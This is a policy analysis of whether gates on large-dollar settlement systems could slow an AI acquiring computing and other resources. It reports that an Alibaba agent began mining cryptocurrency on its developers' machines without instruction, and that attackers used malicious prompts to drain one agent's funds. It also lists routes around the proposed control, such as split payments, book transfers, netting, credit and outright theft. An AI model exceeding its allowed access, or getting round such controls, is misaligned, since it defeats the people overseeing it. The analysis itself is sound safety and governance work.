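# Payment settlement systems as a limit on how fast an AI can acquire resources

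## How large payments settle, and the case for a gate

Settlement is the step at which one bank pays another what it owes, usually through a change in the two banks' balances at a central bank. When a company wires money to a supplier at another bank, the company's balance falls, the supplier's balance rises, and the company's bank pays the supplier's bank. Banks settle most large US dollar payments through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve Banks run, or CHIPS, which a private company called The Clearing House runs. Banks send many of the orders that start international payments over SWIFT, a messaging network.

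Some researchers who worry about advanced AI want machines to refuse dangerous actions unless the request comes with a proof that it obeys stated rules. Settlement is one place where governments could put such a check. A gate is a check that a transfer above a set size (the threshold) must pass before it settles. An AI trying to acquire computing power, equipment and labour would have to pay for them, or get somebody else to pay. If large payments all cross a few systems, a gate there might slow the buying enough for people to notice and respond. Whether it would help depends at least as much on how banks pay each other as on the AI.

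### A $50 million payment within the United States

Suppose a company in Ohio buys $50 million of servers from a seller in Texas, and the two use different banks. The buyer orders its bank to pay. The bank confirms that the order came from its customer, that the customer has the money or the credit, and that neither party is on a sanctions list. Then it takes $50 million off the buyer's balance. The bank now owes its customer less, but no money has left the bank yet, and it still has to pay the seller's bank.

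Both banks hold accounts at a Federal Reserve Bank. The buyer's bank sends Fedwire an order that identifies the receiving bank and the amount, and Fedwire debits one account and credits the other. The seller's bank then adds $50 million to the seller's balance. *Fedwire Funds Service* (Badev, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of Fedwire payments from 2004 to 2020 for the Federal Reserve Board, classes the system as real-time gross settlement, in which each payment settles individually, immediately and in full.

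The transfer is final and irrevocable once Fedwire has processed it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire and National Settlement Services*. A bank that finds it has paid a thief must ask the receiving bank to return the money, or go to court. So a check meant to stop a payment has to run before settlement, though a later check can still start an investigation.

At present, very little stands in the way at that point. Reserve Bank staff don't need to manually handle an order that a bank sends online. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Funds Service 2026 Fee Schedules* lists a basic charge of 97 cents or less per transfer, before surcharges. The size of the purchase is no obstacle either, since a single Fedwire payment can be up to one cent under $10 billion.

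If the buyer and the seller use the same bank, the bank just lowers the buyer's balance and raises the seller's on its own books. Bankers call this a book transfer. It never reaches Fedwire, so a gate on Fedwire would not apply to it.

The buyer's bank may also be able to use CHIPS. It has only 42 participants, but they are large, and it appeals to them because it nets payments. Say Bank A owes Bank B $50 million for the servers, while Bank B owes Bank A $48 million for something else. Over Fedwire those are two payments, and each bank needs a balance or an overdraft to cover its own. With netting, the debts offset each other and a $2 million transfer settles both. When CHIPS opened in 1970, it settled each day's payments the following morning. It moved to same-day settlement in 1981, and since 2001 it has combined real-time and netted settlement, as Badev and colleagues recount. Participants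 can give a payment priority or let it wait for others that offset it, according to The Clearing House. Once CHIPS releases and settles a payment, the payment is as final as one on Fedwire.

A gate on Fedwire alone would therefore leave CHIPS available as a way around it. Gating both looks feasible, at least in terms of regulatory authority. US regulators have designated the operator of CHIPS as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve Board supervises it and sets its risk-management standards. The engineering is less simple, because a CHIPS payment held at a gate can't be netted against other banks' payments while it waits.

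### The same payment across a border

The seller might instead be in Malaysia, with the price still in dollars. Some foreign banks have a US branch with its own account at the Federal Reserve. If the seller's bank does not, it can hold a dollar account at a bank in New York, called its correspondent bank. The buyer's bank pays the correspondent over Fedwire or CHIPS and passes along the details of the seller and the seller's bank. The correspondent credits the Malaysian bank's account on its own books and sends a SWIFT message to report that $50 million has come in and for whom. The Malaysian bank then credits the seller. The Malaysian bank now has a larger claim on the New York bank, though no dollars have physically moved.

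When the buyer is in Malaysia and the seller is in Texas, a SWIFT message starts the payment. In it, the Malaysian bank orders its correspondent to pay $50 million from the account it holds there, and the correspondent then makes the payment through Fedwire or CHIPS. A correspondent will normally carry out an authenticated order, and the thieves who sent orders in Bangladesh Bank's name in 2016 relied on this.

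Swift holds no money at any stage of either payment. Its *Fighting illegal financial activities* describes it as solely a carrier of messages, which holds no assets or accounts for customers and takes no part in clearing or settling. Only the sending and receiving institutions control what the messages contain. Swift's *Who we are* lists more than 12,500 institutions on the network and over 53 million messages a day on FIN, its main messaging service. Three quarters of payments on the network reach the destination bank within ten minutes, so even a one-day hold would be a large change for those payments.

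Because messaging and settlement are separate, a gate could sit at either, with different weaknesses. A bank that loses SWIFT loses the usual way of requesting a payment, but it keeps its dollar account and can still move money if its correspondent accepts orders through another channel. A bank that loses its correspondent has no dollars to send. A gate in the messaging network would act early and reach many currencies at once, but banks could avoid it by agreeing on another way to send orders. A gate at the Federal Reserve would be harder to avoid for any payment that requires a change in balances held there, because those balances exist nowhere else.

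Some large dollar payments never pass through Fedwire or CHIPS. If the buyer's bank and the seller's bank both hold dollar accounts at the same correspondent, the correspondent can move $50 million from one account to the other on its own books. It is hard to establish how common this is for large sums. Swift reports that 86% of payments on its network go directly between two banks or through a single intermediary. That figure counts payments, not dollars, and some of those payments will have passed through Fedwire or CHIPS. Still, such short chains are clearly normal, and they can settle entirely on one bank's books.

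### How much passes, and through whose accounts

Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, gives a daily average of 886,695 transfers, with an average value of more than $5 million. That comes to roughly $4.6 trillion a day. CHIPS adds about $2.2 trillion a day in some 660,000 payments, according to figures through April in The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026).

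Two other domestic systems, ACH and FedNow, carry far less money. ACH, which handles payroll and bills in batches, carried 35.2 billion payments in 2025. Nacha's *Same Day ACH and Business-to-Business Payments Propel ACH Network Volume Growth* (2026) puts their total value at $93 trillion, about a third of what Fedwire moved in a single quarter. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, settled about 5 million payments in the second quarter of 2026, and Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow* (2026) puts the average at $54,957. But Payments Dive reports that the Federal Reserve has said it will raise the limit on a FedNow payment from $1 million to $10 million. Five payments at the new limit would cover the whole server purchase.

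Fedwire transfers average $5 million, but most are far smaller. In 2020 the mean transfer was $4.57 million, the median was $24,500, and a quarter of transfers were below about $3,600. The table uses the shares that Badev and colleagues found for 2004 to 2020. The last column applies them to the daily volume of early 2026, assuming the distribution has not changed much since.

| Size of transfer | Share of transfers | Share of value | Transfers a day, early 2026 (estimate) |
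|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | about 90% | 1–2% | 798,000 |
| $1 million to $100 million | about 9% | 23–24% | 80,000 |
| Over $100 million | about 1% | close to 75% | 8,900 |

The $50 million payment falls in the middle row. A $1 million threshold would catch it along with about 89,000 other transfers that day, while a $100 million threshold would miss it.

This skew is a large part of the idea's appeal, because a check on one transfer in ten would cover nearly all the money. But Badev and colleagues caution that Fedwire activity mostly reflects the financial sector, and they put its total value in 2020 at about 40 times US GDP. Much of the value above $100 million is probably banks and funds lending to each other, moving cash between accounts and paying for securities. A gate that covers 98% of the value on Fedwire would therefore not necessarily cover 98% of the purchases through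 which an AI, or its owner, would build up resources. Those purchases are a small part of the total, and many of them may be much smaller than the transfers that make up most of the value.

The money also comes from few senders. Over the same period, the ten accounts that sent the most made up about 65% of daily value on average, and the top twenty about 75%. About 5,100 institutions had accounts with positive balances in 2020, down from 7,690 in 2004. For banks' wire transfers in general, the Federal Reserve's *Notes on the Top 100 Data, DFIPS (CY 2015-2022)* reports that the hundred largest institutions originated 91.4% by number and 99.3% by value in 2021.

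That suggests the check could also go inside the large banks. A rule binding a hundred institutions would cover almost all wire value and, unlike a gate on Fedwire, could also cover book transfers on those banks' own ledgers. It would leave out the smaller institutions. If their 0.7% share held for Fedwire today, it would come to around $32 billion a day, or several hundred server purchases of the size described here.

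Any gate would also have to work fast. In the median minute of 2020, Fedwire settled around 400 payments worth about $1 billion in total, so it settled $50 million about every three seconds.

US officials already worry that AI could break these systems. Mueller reported in June 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became more active in AI policy after financial institutions warned him that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Private alternatives exist but could not handle all the transactions if Fedwire went down. A gate addresses a different danger, an AI that acquires resources by using the payment system as intended. The two dangers are connected, because an AI that could alter balances at a Reserve Bank would not need to pass a gate, and a gate could itself fail and stop payments.

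### Where the idea of a gate comes from

The idea of machine-checked permission for dangerous actions owes much to the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they observe that an AI's computations harm people only when those computations lead to actions in the world. They conclude that training an AI to behave well is not enough, and that the machines and infrastructure it acts through should be able to block dangerous actions.

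Tegmark and Omohundro propose doing this with provable contracts. A provable contract states, in a formal language, the conditions under which an action is allowed. Whoever wants to act must supply a proof that the conditions hold. Secure hardware checks the proof, and the machine operates only if the proof is valid. They present this as a generalisation of the "smart contracts" on blockchains, which release a transaction only when specified code has run correctly. Meta-contracts set the rules for changing the contracts, for instance by a defined voting procedure.

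The scheme is plausible because checking a proof is quick and simple, even when finding it means searching an exponentially large space of candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for the proof language MetaMath that is 300 lines of code. People can therefore let a powerful AI find the proof and trust only the short program that checks it, whether or not the AI means well. Tegmark and Omohundro also prefer a machine to a human official here because they expect advanced AIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

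In 2024, David Dalrymple and many co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a wider framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification, given the model.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper does not discuss banks or payment systems. Their list of things to lock down starts with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run AI, the factories that make those chips and the factories' supply chains. Elsewhere they add drones, robots and DNA synthesis machines. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses an AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They list the points at which provable checks would stop the plan: the design software, the chips, the sale of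 the chips, the synthesis machine and the drones. They do not include the payment to the laboratory. The only money they discuss is cryptocurrency, either as something for an AI to steal or as a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens that a chip needs to keep working.

The payment case extends their idea; they did not propose it. It fits rather well in one respect, because a settlement system is already a computer that decides whether to change two account balances, and no money moves until it does. A provable contract on a drone, by contrast, needs tamper-proof hardware around a physical object that an adversary may be holding. Making a settlement system proof-gated would add a condition to a decision its software already makes, so that a transfer settles only when a machine has verified a proof that stated rules are met.

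The fit is poor in another respect, because the check on a DNA synthesiser can examine the sequence the machine is about to make, while a settlement system has an amount, two banks and some details about the parties. Those details have become richer since Fedwire moved to ISO 20022, an international message format, in July 2025, according to a release on Business Wire. But any harm would come several steps after the payment, from what somebody does with the servers. In the terms of the 2024 framework, the verifier and the specification are the easy parts of a payment gate and the model of the world is the weak one, since a machine can verify the signature on a statement about a buyer but not whether the statement is true.

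Instead of requiring proofs, a gate could impose a hold, which is a fixed delay before any transfer above the threshold settles. A hold requires no judgement about the buyer, but it would also delay every honest buyer whose transfer exceeds the threshold.

### Who would be buying

"An AI acquiring resources" can describe three quite different situations, and a gate would do different work in each.

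In one case, the AI has no lawful owner. It might be a stolen copy, or one that has escaped its developer's control and runs on computers without authorisation. No bank would knowingly give it an account, so to send a large payment through Fedwire it would have to take over somebody else's account or forge an order. A rule that demanded proof of who owns the money would at least add another obstacle. But an AI in this position also has the strongest reason to avoid banks, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what the AI could do without them.

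In another, the AI acts behind a person or a company that passes identity checks. The director may be an accomplice, or somebody who took the job online and believes the employer is human. The company has a registration number, a bank account and a beneficial owner, the person who on paper ultimately controls and profits from it. Everything the company tells its bank could be accurate as far as the bank can check. A gate that checks the buyer's identity would let the payment through. A hold would still delay it, and somebody might notice that a small consultancy has begun ordering thousands of servers.

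A company might also openly buy resources for its own AI. There would be nothing to uncover, because the order lists the buyer, the seller and the goods. A gate would slow these purchases only if a law limited how much such a company may buy, or how fast. The law would then be the main constraint, and the payment system would be one of several places to enforce it. Chip sales are another, and Tegmark and Omohundro would start there.

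One of these situations can turn into another. A company might let an AI place orders within a budget and later find that it no longer understands what the orders are for. The bank would see no change, because the same customer would still be paying from the same account.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a gate needs all of the following to be true.

1. Acquiring resources quickly requires large transfers.
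2. Those transfers cross a small number of systems.
3. A gate on those systems can pick out the right transfers, or delay them.
4. Other routes for the same value are slower, smaller or dearer.
5. The cost to everyone else is bearable.

The conclusion is that a gate would make an AI, or the people running it, take longer to gather resources, and that the delay would give others enough time to react. This claim is only about speed, so it can be true even if the gate stops nobody permanently and some money gets through.

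Lowering the threshold makes the first premise easier to defend, because fewer purchases fall below it, but makes the fifth harder to defend, because more honest payments get caught. On the estimates above, lowering it from $100 million to $1 million multiplies the number of affected transfers by ten. The "or" in the third premise matters because delaying transfers is technically easy, but picking out the right ones is not. A gate that can't pick them out has to delay everybody's, so the case then depends more on the fifth premise. The fourth premise is needed because payers tend to switch to another route when one is closed or slowed. If it fails, the strength of the second premise hardly matters.

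Which premise is weakest depends on the buyer. For an AI without a lawful owner, it is probably the fourth. For an AI that buys through a respectable front, it is the third. For a company that buys openly, it is the fifth, and it is also uncertain whether any legislature would pass the limit that the gate is supposed to enforce.

The way payments settle bears most directly on the second premise, which it partly supports. A large dollar payment between customers of different American banks normally goes through Fedwire or CHIPS, but a payment between customers of the same bank does not, nor does one between two foreign banks that share a correspondent. A buyer can also avoid both systems by opening an account where its main suppliers bank. The premise is therefore weaker for buyers who have planned around a gate, unless the rule also covers transfers on the large banks' own books.

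The premise also applies only to dollars, and other currencies have their own settlement systems. According to figures that Badev and colleagues cite, real-time gross settlement systems worldwide moved $3,090 trillion in 2016, of which Fedwire moved about $767 trillion. A gate in the United States would cover roughly a quarter of the flow, and gating the rest would require the agreement of other central banks.

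## Does acquiring resources quickly require large transfers?

The first two premises are that acquiring resources quickly requires large transfers and that those transfers pass through a small number of systems. These premises matter only if an AI would try to acquire resources, and philosophers disagree about whether it would.

### Why an AI might seek resources

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the best-known argument that an AI would try to acquire resources. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one of these. His example is a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would play better with money for chess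 books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to get both, and nothing in its goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks.

Omohundro also argues that such a system will prefer to acquire resources sooner, because it can use them for longer and stop others from getting them first. A gate would frustrate this preference. But he lists trade as only one way to get resources from others, alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder. A gate on settlement would affect trade and the theft of bank money, but not much else on the list. He also expects these systems to become more efficient. An improvement in efficiency uses resources once and benefits the system for the rest of its life, so an AI that met a gate might respond partly by doing more with the computers it already had.

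The main objection is that something can be useful for a goal without an agent going after it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

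- Certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support the first claim but fall well short of establishing the third. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but only a far worse error would make an AI indifferent to what happens to people. He also argues that language models understand instructions too well to make the crude mistakes in the standard examples. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does several hours into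 a task with tools and a budget.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Omohundro's view with a formal model. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each position t in the tree offers a set of lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to every outcome. The agent values a position at the best expected utility it can get from there:

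u(t) = the maximum of u(l) over all lotteries l available at t

Tarsney represents ignorance about what the agent ultimately cares about by drawing its utility function u at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with a random u is more likely than not to pursue it.

Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers, plus a few more. Then A is at least as good as B whatever the agent's goals, so an observer can predict that the agent will not prefer B. Extra money seems to add options in this way, since the agent can leave it unspent, but getting the money can remove other options. An AI that buys $50 million of servers in a week gains computing power but may also attract an investigator, in which case its positions before and after the purchase each offer options that the other lacks. Which is better then depends on the AI's goals.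 Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so the theory often makes no prediction. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, though a one-day hold on payments might not hinder such an AI much.

Tarsney models the agent as maximising expected utility, which he acknowledges is a substantive assumption. He also reports a narrower objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them.

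The case for a gate can still hold despite most of this, because it requires only that some AIs, or some of the people running them, try to buy a lot quickly. That is a much weaker assumption than Thorstad's third claim. A company that openly buys computing power for its AI does so because its owners want it for ordinary commercial reasons, whether or not the AI has any drives. The argument about drives matters most for an AI with no lawful owner, since nobody else would be deciding what it should acquire.

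### What AI agents have done with money

There are few recorded cases so far of AI agents acquiring resources quickly. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) collects several. In one, an agent known as Truth Terminal received a crypto wallet containing GOAT, a "meme" token whose price depends mostly on attention, and promoted the token until its holding was worth more than $1 million. Selling a large holding of such a token would probably push its price down, so the agent might not have been able to turn it into $1 million to spend.

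In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent built by OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave away almost everything it had. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) reports that it sent tokens worth $441,000 to a social media user who had asked for a small donation. Marino and Juels put the sum at $450,000 and the intended tip at $100. ForkLog reports one user's explanation that the agent misread a number and sent 52.439 million tokens instead of 52,439.

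The agent's next actions are more relevant to acquiring resources. In the following hours it set people tasks, such as throwing a stone into a river or writing a poem, and sent some of them tokens worth $500 after seeing a photo or video. So an AI has already paid strangers for small pieces of physical work without using a bank.

AIxbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost about $100,000 in March 2025. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), which calls the bot "supposedly autonomous", its maintainer said an attacker had got into the agent's dashboard and used malicious prompts to make it send the money. Marino and Juels also mention that Alibaba researchers found an agent they were developing had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

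None of these agents acquired enough resources to worry a government. Two lost money through mistakes or attacks, and Truth Terminal's gain depended on demand for a joke token. The Alibaba agent comes closest to what Omohundro described, and it made no payment that a gate could have stopped.

All four cases involve crypto, probably because banks don't open accounts for software. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent can't become a party to a conventional financial transaction on its own. Someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and accept liability, whereas a program can control a crypto wallet directly. Agents can still spend bank money if a person lets them. Marino and Juels list several products that let an agent make purchases for a consumer through existing payment networks or bank accounts. The bank's customer is then the person,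 and the bank may not be able to tell whether the person or the agent chose the purchase.

### How much agents spend

Developers have also built payment systems specifically for agents. The best documented is x402, developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare and launched in May 2025. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes how it works. An agent asks a web server for something that costs money, such as a data feed or computing time. The server replies with the standard web code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable instructions for paying. The agent pays, usually in stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to keep the value of a currency), and sends the request again.

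The payments are numerous but very small. Visa reports about $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions since the launch, after adjustments. Vaughn, writing for Forkast, dates that total to 21 April 2026 and calculates an average of 14 cents per transaction. Fedwire settles, on average, $15 million in well under a second.

Later figures are similar. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, and that over 87% were for ten cents or less. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* reports that in the busiest week of 2026 up to early September, agents made 8.7 million transfers worth about $367,950 in total.

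Monthly spending fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

Even these numbers may overstate agents' activity. An analyst at Artemis Analytics removed wallets that were trading with themselves or passing the same money around. For one 30-day period, this reduced the reported $24 million to $1.6 million, according to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. a16z crypto invests in this industry, so it has no obvious reason to understate the figure. Much of the remaining activity may not come from autonomous agents, which PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Court CFOs as Crypto Loses Washington* described in September 2026 as "a sliver" of x402 activity.

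Other systems are smaller or newer. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited claim that agents on a platform called Virtuals have paid each other over $3 million. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and a payments blockchain called Tempo, only went live in March 2026, but Mao and colleagues consider it the most mature of the group.

Agents' low spending reflects what people currently let them buy, which is mostly data and small amounts of computing, so it isn't evidence of a lasting limit on what agents can do. Setting up an agent to pay has become much quicker. The median time between first funding a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chainalysis figures.

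### What different amounts of computing cost

Whether a buyer needs large transfers depends on what it is buying and how often it pays. Suppose a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, rents for $2.50 an hour and costs $30,000 to buy. These are round numbers, and real prices vary with the chip and the contract. Renting 1,000 GPUs then costs $2,500 an hour, or $1.8 million for a 30-day month. That is more than the $1.6 million that all agents using x402 spent in the 30 days Artemis examined.

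For a medium-sized company, though, $1.8 million a month is an ordinary bill. The company could pay by invoice and might put part of the bill on company cards. The table shows which purchases a gate would catch at two possible thresholds if it checks each payment separately.

| Purchase | Total cost | Caught at $1 million? | Caught at $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GPUs, rented for a month | $180,000 | No | No |
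| 1,000 GPUs, rented for a month | $1.8 million | If paid monthly, but not weekly ($420,000) | No |
| 500 contractors at $8,000 each for a month | $4 million | No | No |
| 10,000 GPUs, rented for a month | $18 million | If paid monthly or weekly, but not daily ($600,000) | No |
| $50 million of servers | $50 million | Yes, unless split into 50 payments | No |
| 100,000 GPUs, rented for a month | $180 million | Yes, even if paid daily ($6 million) | Only if paid monthly |
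| 100,000 GPUs, bought outright | $3 billion | Yes, unless split into 3,000 payments | Yes, unless split into 30 payments |

With a $1 million threshold, a buyer who pays daily could rent about 16,600 GPUs without making a single payment that the gate would check. If the price doubled, the buyer could still rent about 8,300. A $100 million threshold would miss nearly all renting and mainly catch people building data centres. Even they could avoid it by splitting their payments across about thirty invoices. Labour is hardest to catch at either threshold because employers pay each person separately. A business could hire hundreds of people without any single payment reaching $10,000.

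Renting lets an AI use a data centre without making the large payments needed to build one. A frontier data centre costs billions of dollars, but the cloud company that built it has already paid for the chips, the building and the power supply, and its customers pay by the hour. The settlement system might have delayed the company's payments, but they were made months or years earlier, and the company may never have heard of the AI that now uses the chips.

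Applying the threshold to a buyer's total spending over a month would catch the 1,000 GPUs however often the buyer paid. Fedwire would then have to link payments made by the same buyer from different accounts, perhaps at different banks, and keep a running total for each buyer, though a buyer with several companies would have several totals.

Payments of this size also don't need to use Fedwire or CHIPS. FedNow raised its limit to $10 million in November 2025, so it can carry a month's rent for 1,000 or even 5,000 GPUs in one payment. ACH can carry smaller invoices. If the gate's threshold is low enough to catch rented computing, the gate has to cover FedNow and ACH as well, which adds to the "small number of systems".

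### Buying without a large settled transfer

All three kinds of buyer can split a bill into many small payments: an AI without a lawful owner, an AI behind a respectable front company, and a company buying openly for its own AI. For an ownerless AI, this may be the only way to buy anything with money it holds itself. It could pay for data and short periods of computing from a crypto wallet, probably at the scale of thousands of dollars at first. A front company can buy much more, because cloud providers will send it regular invoices. It can keep splitting payments until its suppliers start asking questions, as a chip supplier surely would if asked to divide one order into 3,000 invoices. How much splitting slows a buyer down depends on how many payments it can make at once.

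Some small payments don't settle individually. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes systems in which two agents exchange signed promises as they trade and later settle the total in a single transaction. The Machine Payments Protocol has a similar option, in which the buyer sets money aside in advance and signs a voucher for each use. This could make a gate more useful, since it combines thousands of payments into one larger payment. But the settlement comes after the buyer has used the service, so holding it up would not delay the purchase.

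A front company only has to open one more account, at the supplier's bank, to pay by book transfer. A large company and its main suppliers probably already have accounts at several big banks, so the company might avoid Fedwire without trying. The buyer's balance is the only natural limit on the size of a book transfer.

The buyer has to get the money into its account first, though. If an investor at another bank wires $50 million to the front company, a gate on Fedwire would catch that transfer even if it missed the purchase. The route works best for a buyer whose money arrives in small amounts, such as subscription payments from thousands of customers. An ownerless AI would have to take over an existing account at the right bank, and could then spend only the money already in it.

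A buyer that also sells can reduce what it owes through netting. Suppose an AI company rents $45 million of computing from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider owes it $40 million for the use of its models. If they offset these debts, only $5 million moves between them, and neither bank sees the rest. This netting is harder to check than the netting CHIPS does between banks. CHIPS receives an order for each payment, so a gate could check the full amount before the offsetting starts, but there is no such order when two companies offset their own debts.

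Trading goods or services for resources is mostly useful to companies that buy openly, since they have products that large suppliers want. These companies could cover many millions of dollars of purchases this way. A front company could do the same on a small scale if it ran a real business. An ownerless AI might trade work for computing time, but it would have to find a supplier willing to deal with it.

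Supplier credit causes a different problem because it lets a buyer use resources before paying for them. A supplier that gives customers 60 days to pay would let the renter of 1,000 GPUs use $3.6 million of computing before any money was due. A gate could then hold the payment for a day or a week, but the renter would already have used the computing. If the renter never paid, there would be no payment for the gate to hold.

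How much credit a buyer can get depends on its record. An established AI company might get enough to equip a data centre, particularly if the chips are security for the loan. A new front company would probably have to pay in advance at first and build up a credit limit over months. This would slow it down, but the delay would come from limited credit rather than from the payment settlement system. An AI with no lawful owner has no credit of its own, but it could run up a bill on somebody else's account until the account holder noticed.

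A company can also pay with its own shares. It might give a cloud provider $500 million in shares for the right to use $500 million of computing over the next few years, and no bank would need to move any money. The size of such deals is limited by the company's value, so a leading AI developer could make deals worth billions of dollars. However, they are slow to negotiate, and they are hard to hide because lawyers, directors and accountants all see them. A regulator could review them without involving the payment system.

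Shares in a front company with no valuable business aren't worth accepting as payment. The closest alternative for an ownerless AI would be to issue a crypto token and persuade people to buy it, which Marino and Juels say some agents can already do. Truth Terminal shows that an agent's promotion can raise a token's price, but not that a cloud provider would accept the token.

Finally, a buyer might take resources without paying for them. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into computers, and the Alibaba agent used its developers' machines for a purpose they hadn't chosen. An AI without an owner has the most reason to do this and the least to lose. It is uncertain how much could be acquired this way. Stolen computing tends to be scattered across many machines, which works for running copies of a model but much less well for training a new one, and owners tend to notice when their most expensive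 chips are busy. A front company could also steal, but it would risk losing the respectability that makes it useful. A company that buys openly has little reason to steal, although its AI might do so without permission.

### How far the two premises hold for each buyer

For an AI without a lawful owner, neither premise holds at the start. It can get its first resources through theft, small crypto payments or gifts, none of which involves a large transfer or a settlement system. The premises become more plausible if it tries to grow. It can't rent 10,000 GPUs from a major provider without some legal identity, and it can't steal a data centre's worth of chips without somebody noticing. It would then need a front and would face whatever checks apply to fronts.

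An AI behind a front company needs large transfers to buy servers or build something, but has much less need of them if it rents. At a $1 million threshold, renting more than about 16,600 GPUs from one supplier would force it to make payments that a gate could catch. The gate therefore does limit renting, but only at a large scale. The second premise is weaker than the first for this buyer, because it can legally use the supplier's bank at little cost.

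For a company buying openly, the first premise is nearly true in one sense, because someone has to pay out billions to acquire a frontier data centre. Most of the cash would probably move through Fedwire or CHIPS, or across the books of a few large banks. But credit lets the company get the computing power first and pay later, netting reduces the amount it has to transfer, and share deals let it settle in shares instead of money. Larger and better-known companies can use more of these arrangements.

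The premises are strongest for purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, where payments become awkward to split and renting is limited by what is available. Purchases that large also leave other traces, such as chip orders, building sites and new power lines. The premises are weakest below about $20 million a month, where a buyer can rent a good deal of computing and hire several hundred people without sending any payment that looks unusual.

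## What a gate could check before a transfer settles

The third premise is that a gate can identify the right transfers or, if it can't, delay them. Which transfers it could identify depends on the information available where it is placed. A bank knows a lot about its own customers, a settlement operator knows a little about everybody's payments, and the seller may be the only party that knows what the money is for.

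### Four places for the check

| Place | What it can see | What it can stop | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's bank | The customer's file, balances and payments of every kind | Any payment from its accounts, including book transfers | What the customer holds or spends at other banks |
| Messaging network | The contents of orders sent over it, in many currencies | Delivery of those orders | Whether the money moved; book transfers; orders sent another way |
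| Settlement operator | Every payment between banks on its system | Any of those payments, up to the moment of finality | Customers' files; book transfers; payments on other systems |
| Seller | The goods, the delivery address and often how the buyer uses them | Delivery, even after payment | Where the money came from; purchases from other sellers |

The sender's bank has the best information about the buyer, and governments already require or allow it to make some checks. Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorises a euro transfer. The customer learns within seconds whether the two match, nearly match or don't match, and can pay anyway. So a fast check on ordinary transfers can work across a whole currency area. But this check would not flag a payment to a front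 company that has an account in its own name.

Under the UK's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, a bank can delay a payment until the fourth business day after the order arrives if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. That could help against an AI that tricks an account holder into paying it, but not against a front company, because there the payer is the suspect.

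An older law, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, does cover suspicious payers. A bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal starts a further 31-day freeze that a court can extend. Both delays are long by the standards of payment systems. But buying servers with honestly earned money isn't a crime, so the bank would normally have no reason to ask.

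Swift, the messaging network, could refuse to deliver an order that lacked a required signature or proof. It would have more trouble stopping an order that was false but properly authenticated, like those in the Bangladesh Bank theft.

### What a system-wide view adds

The settlement operator can see payments across many banks, but few details about each payment. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and the Bank of England tested how useful this view is in an experiment called Project Hertha. According to BIS's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, the team generated a year of data containing 308 million artificial payments between 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks. The data included 2,000 simulated money-laundering schemes.

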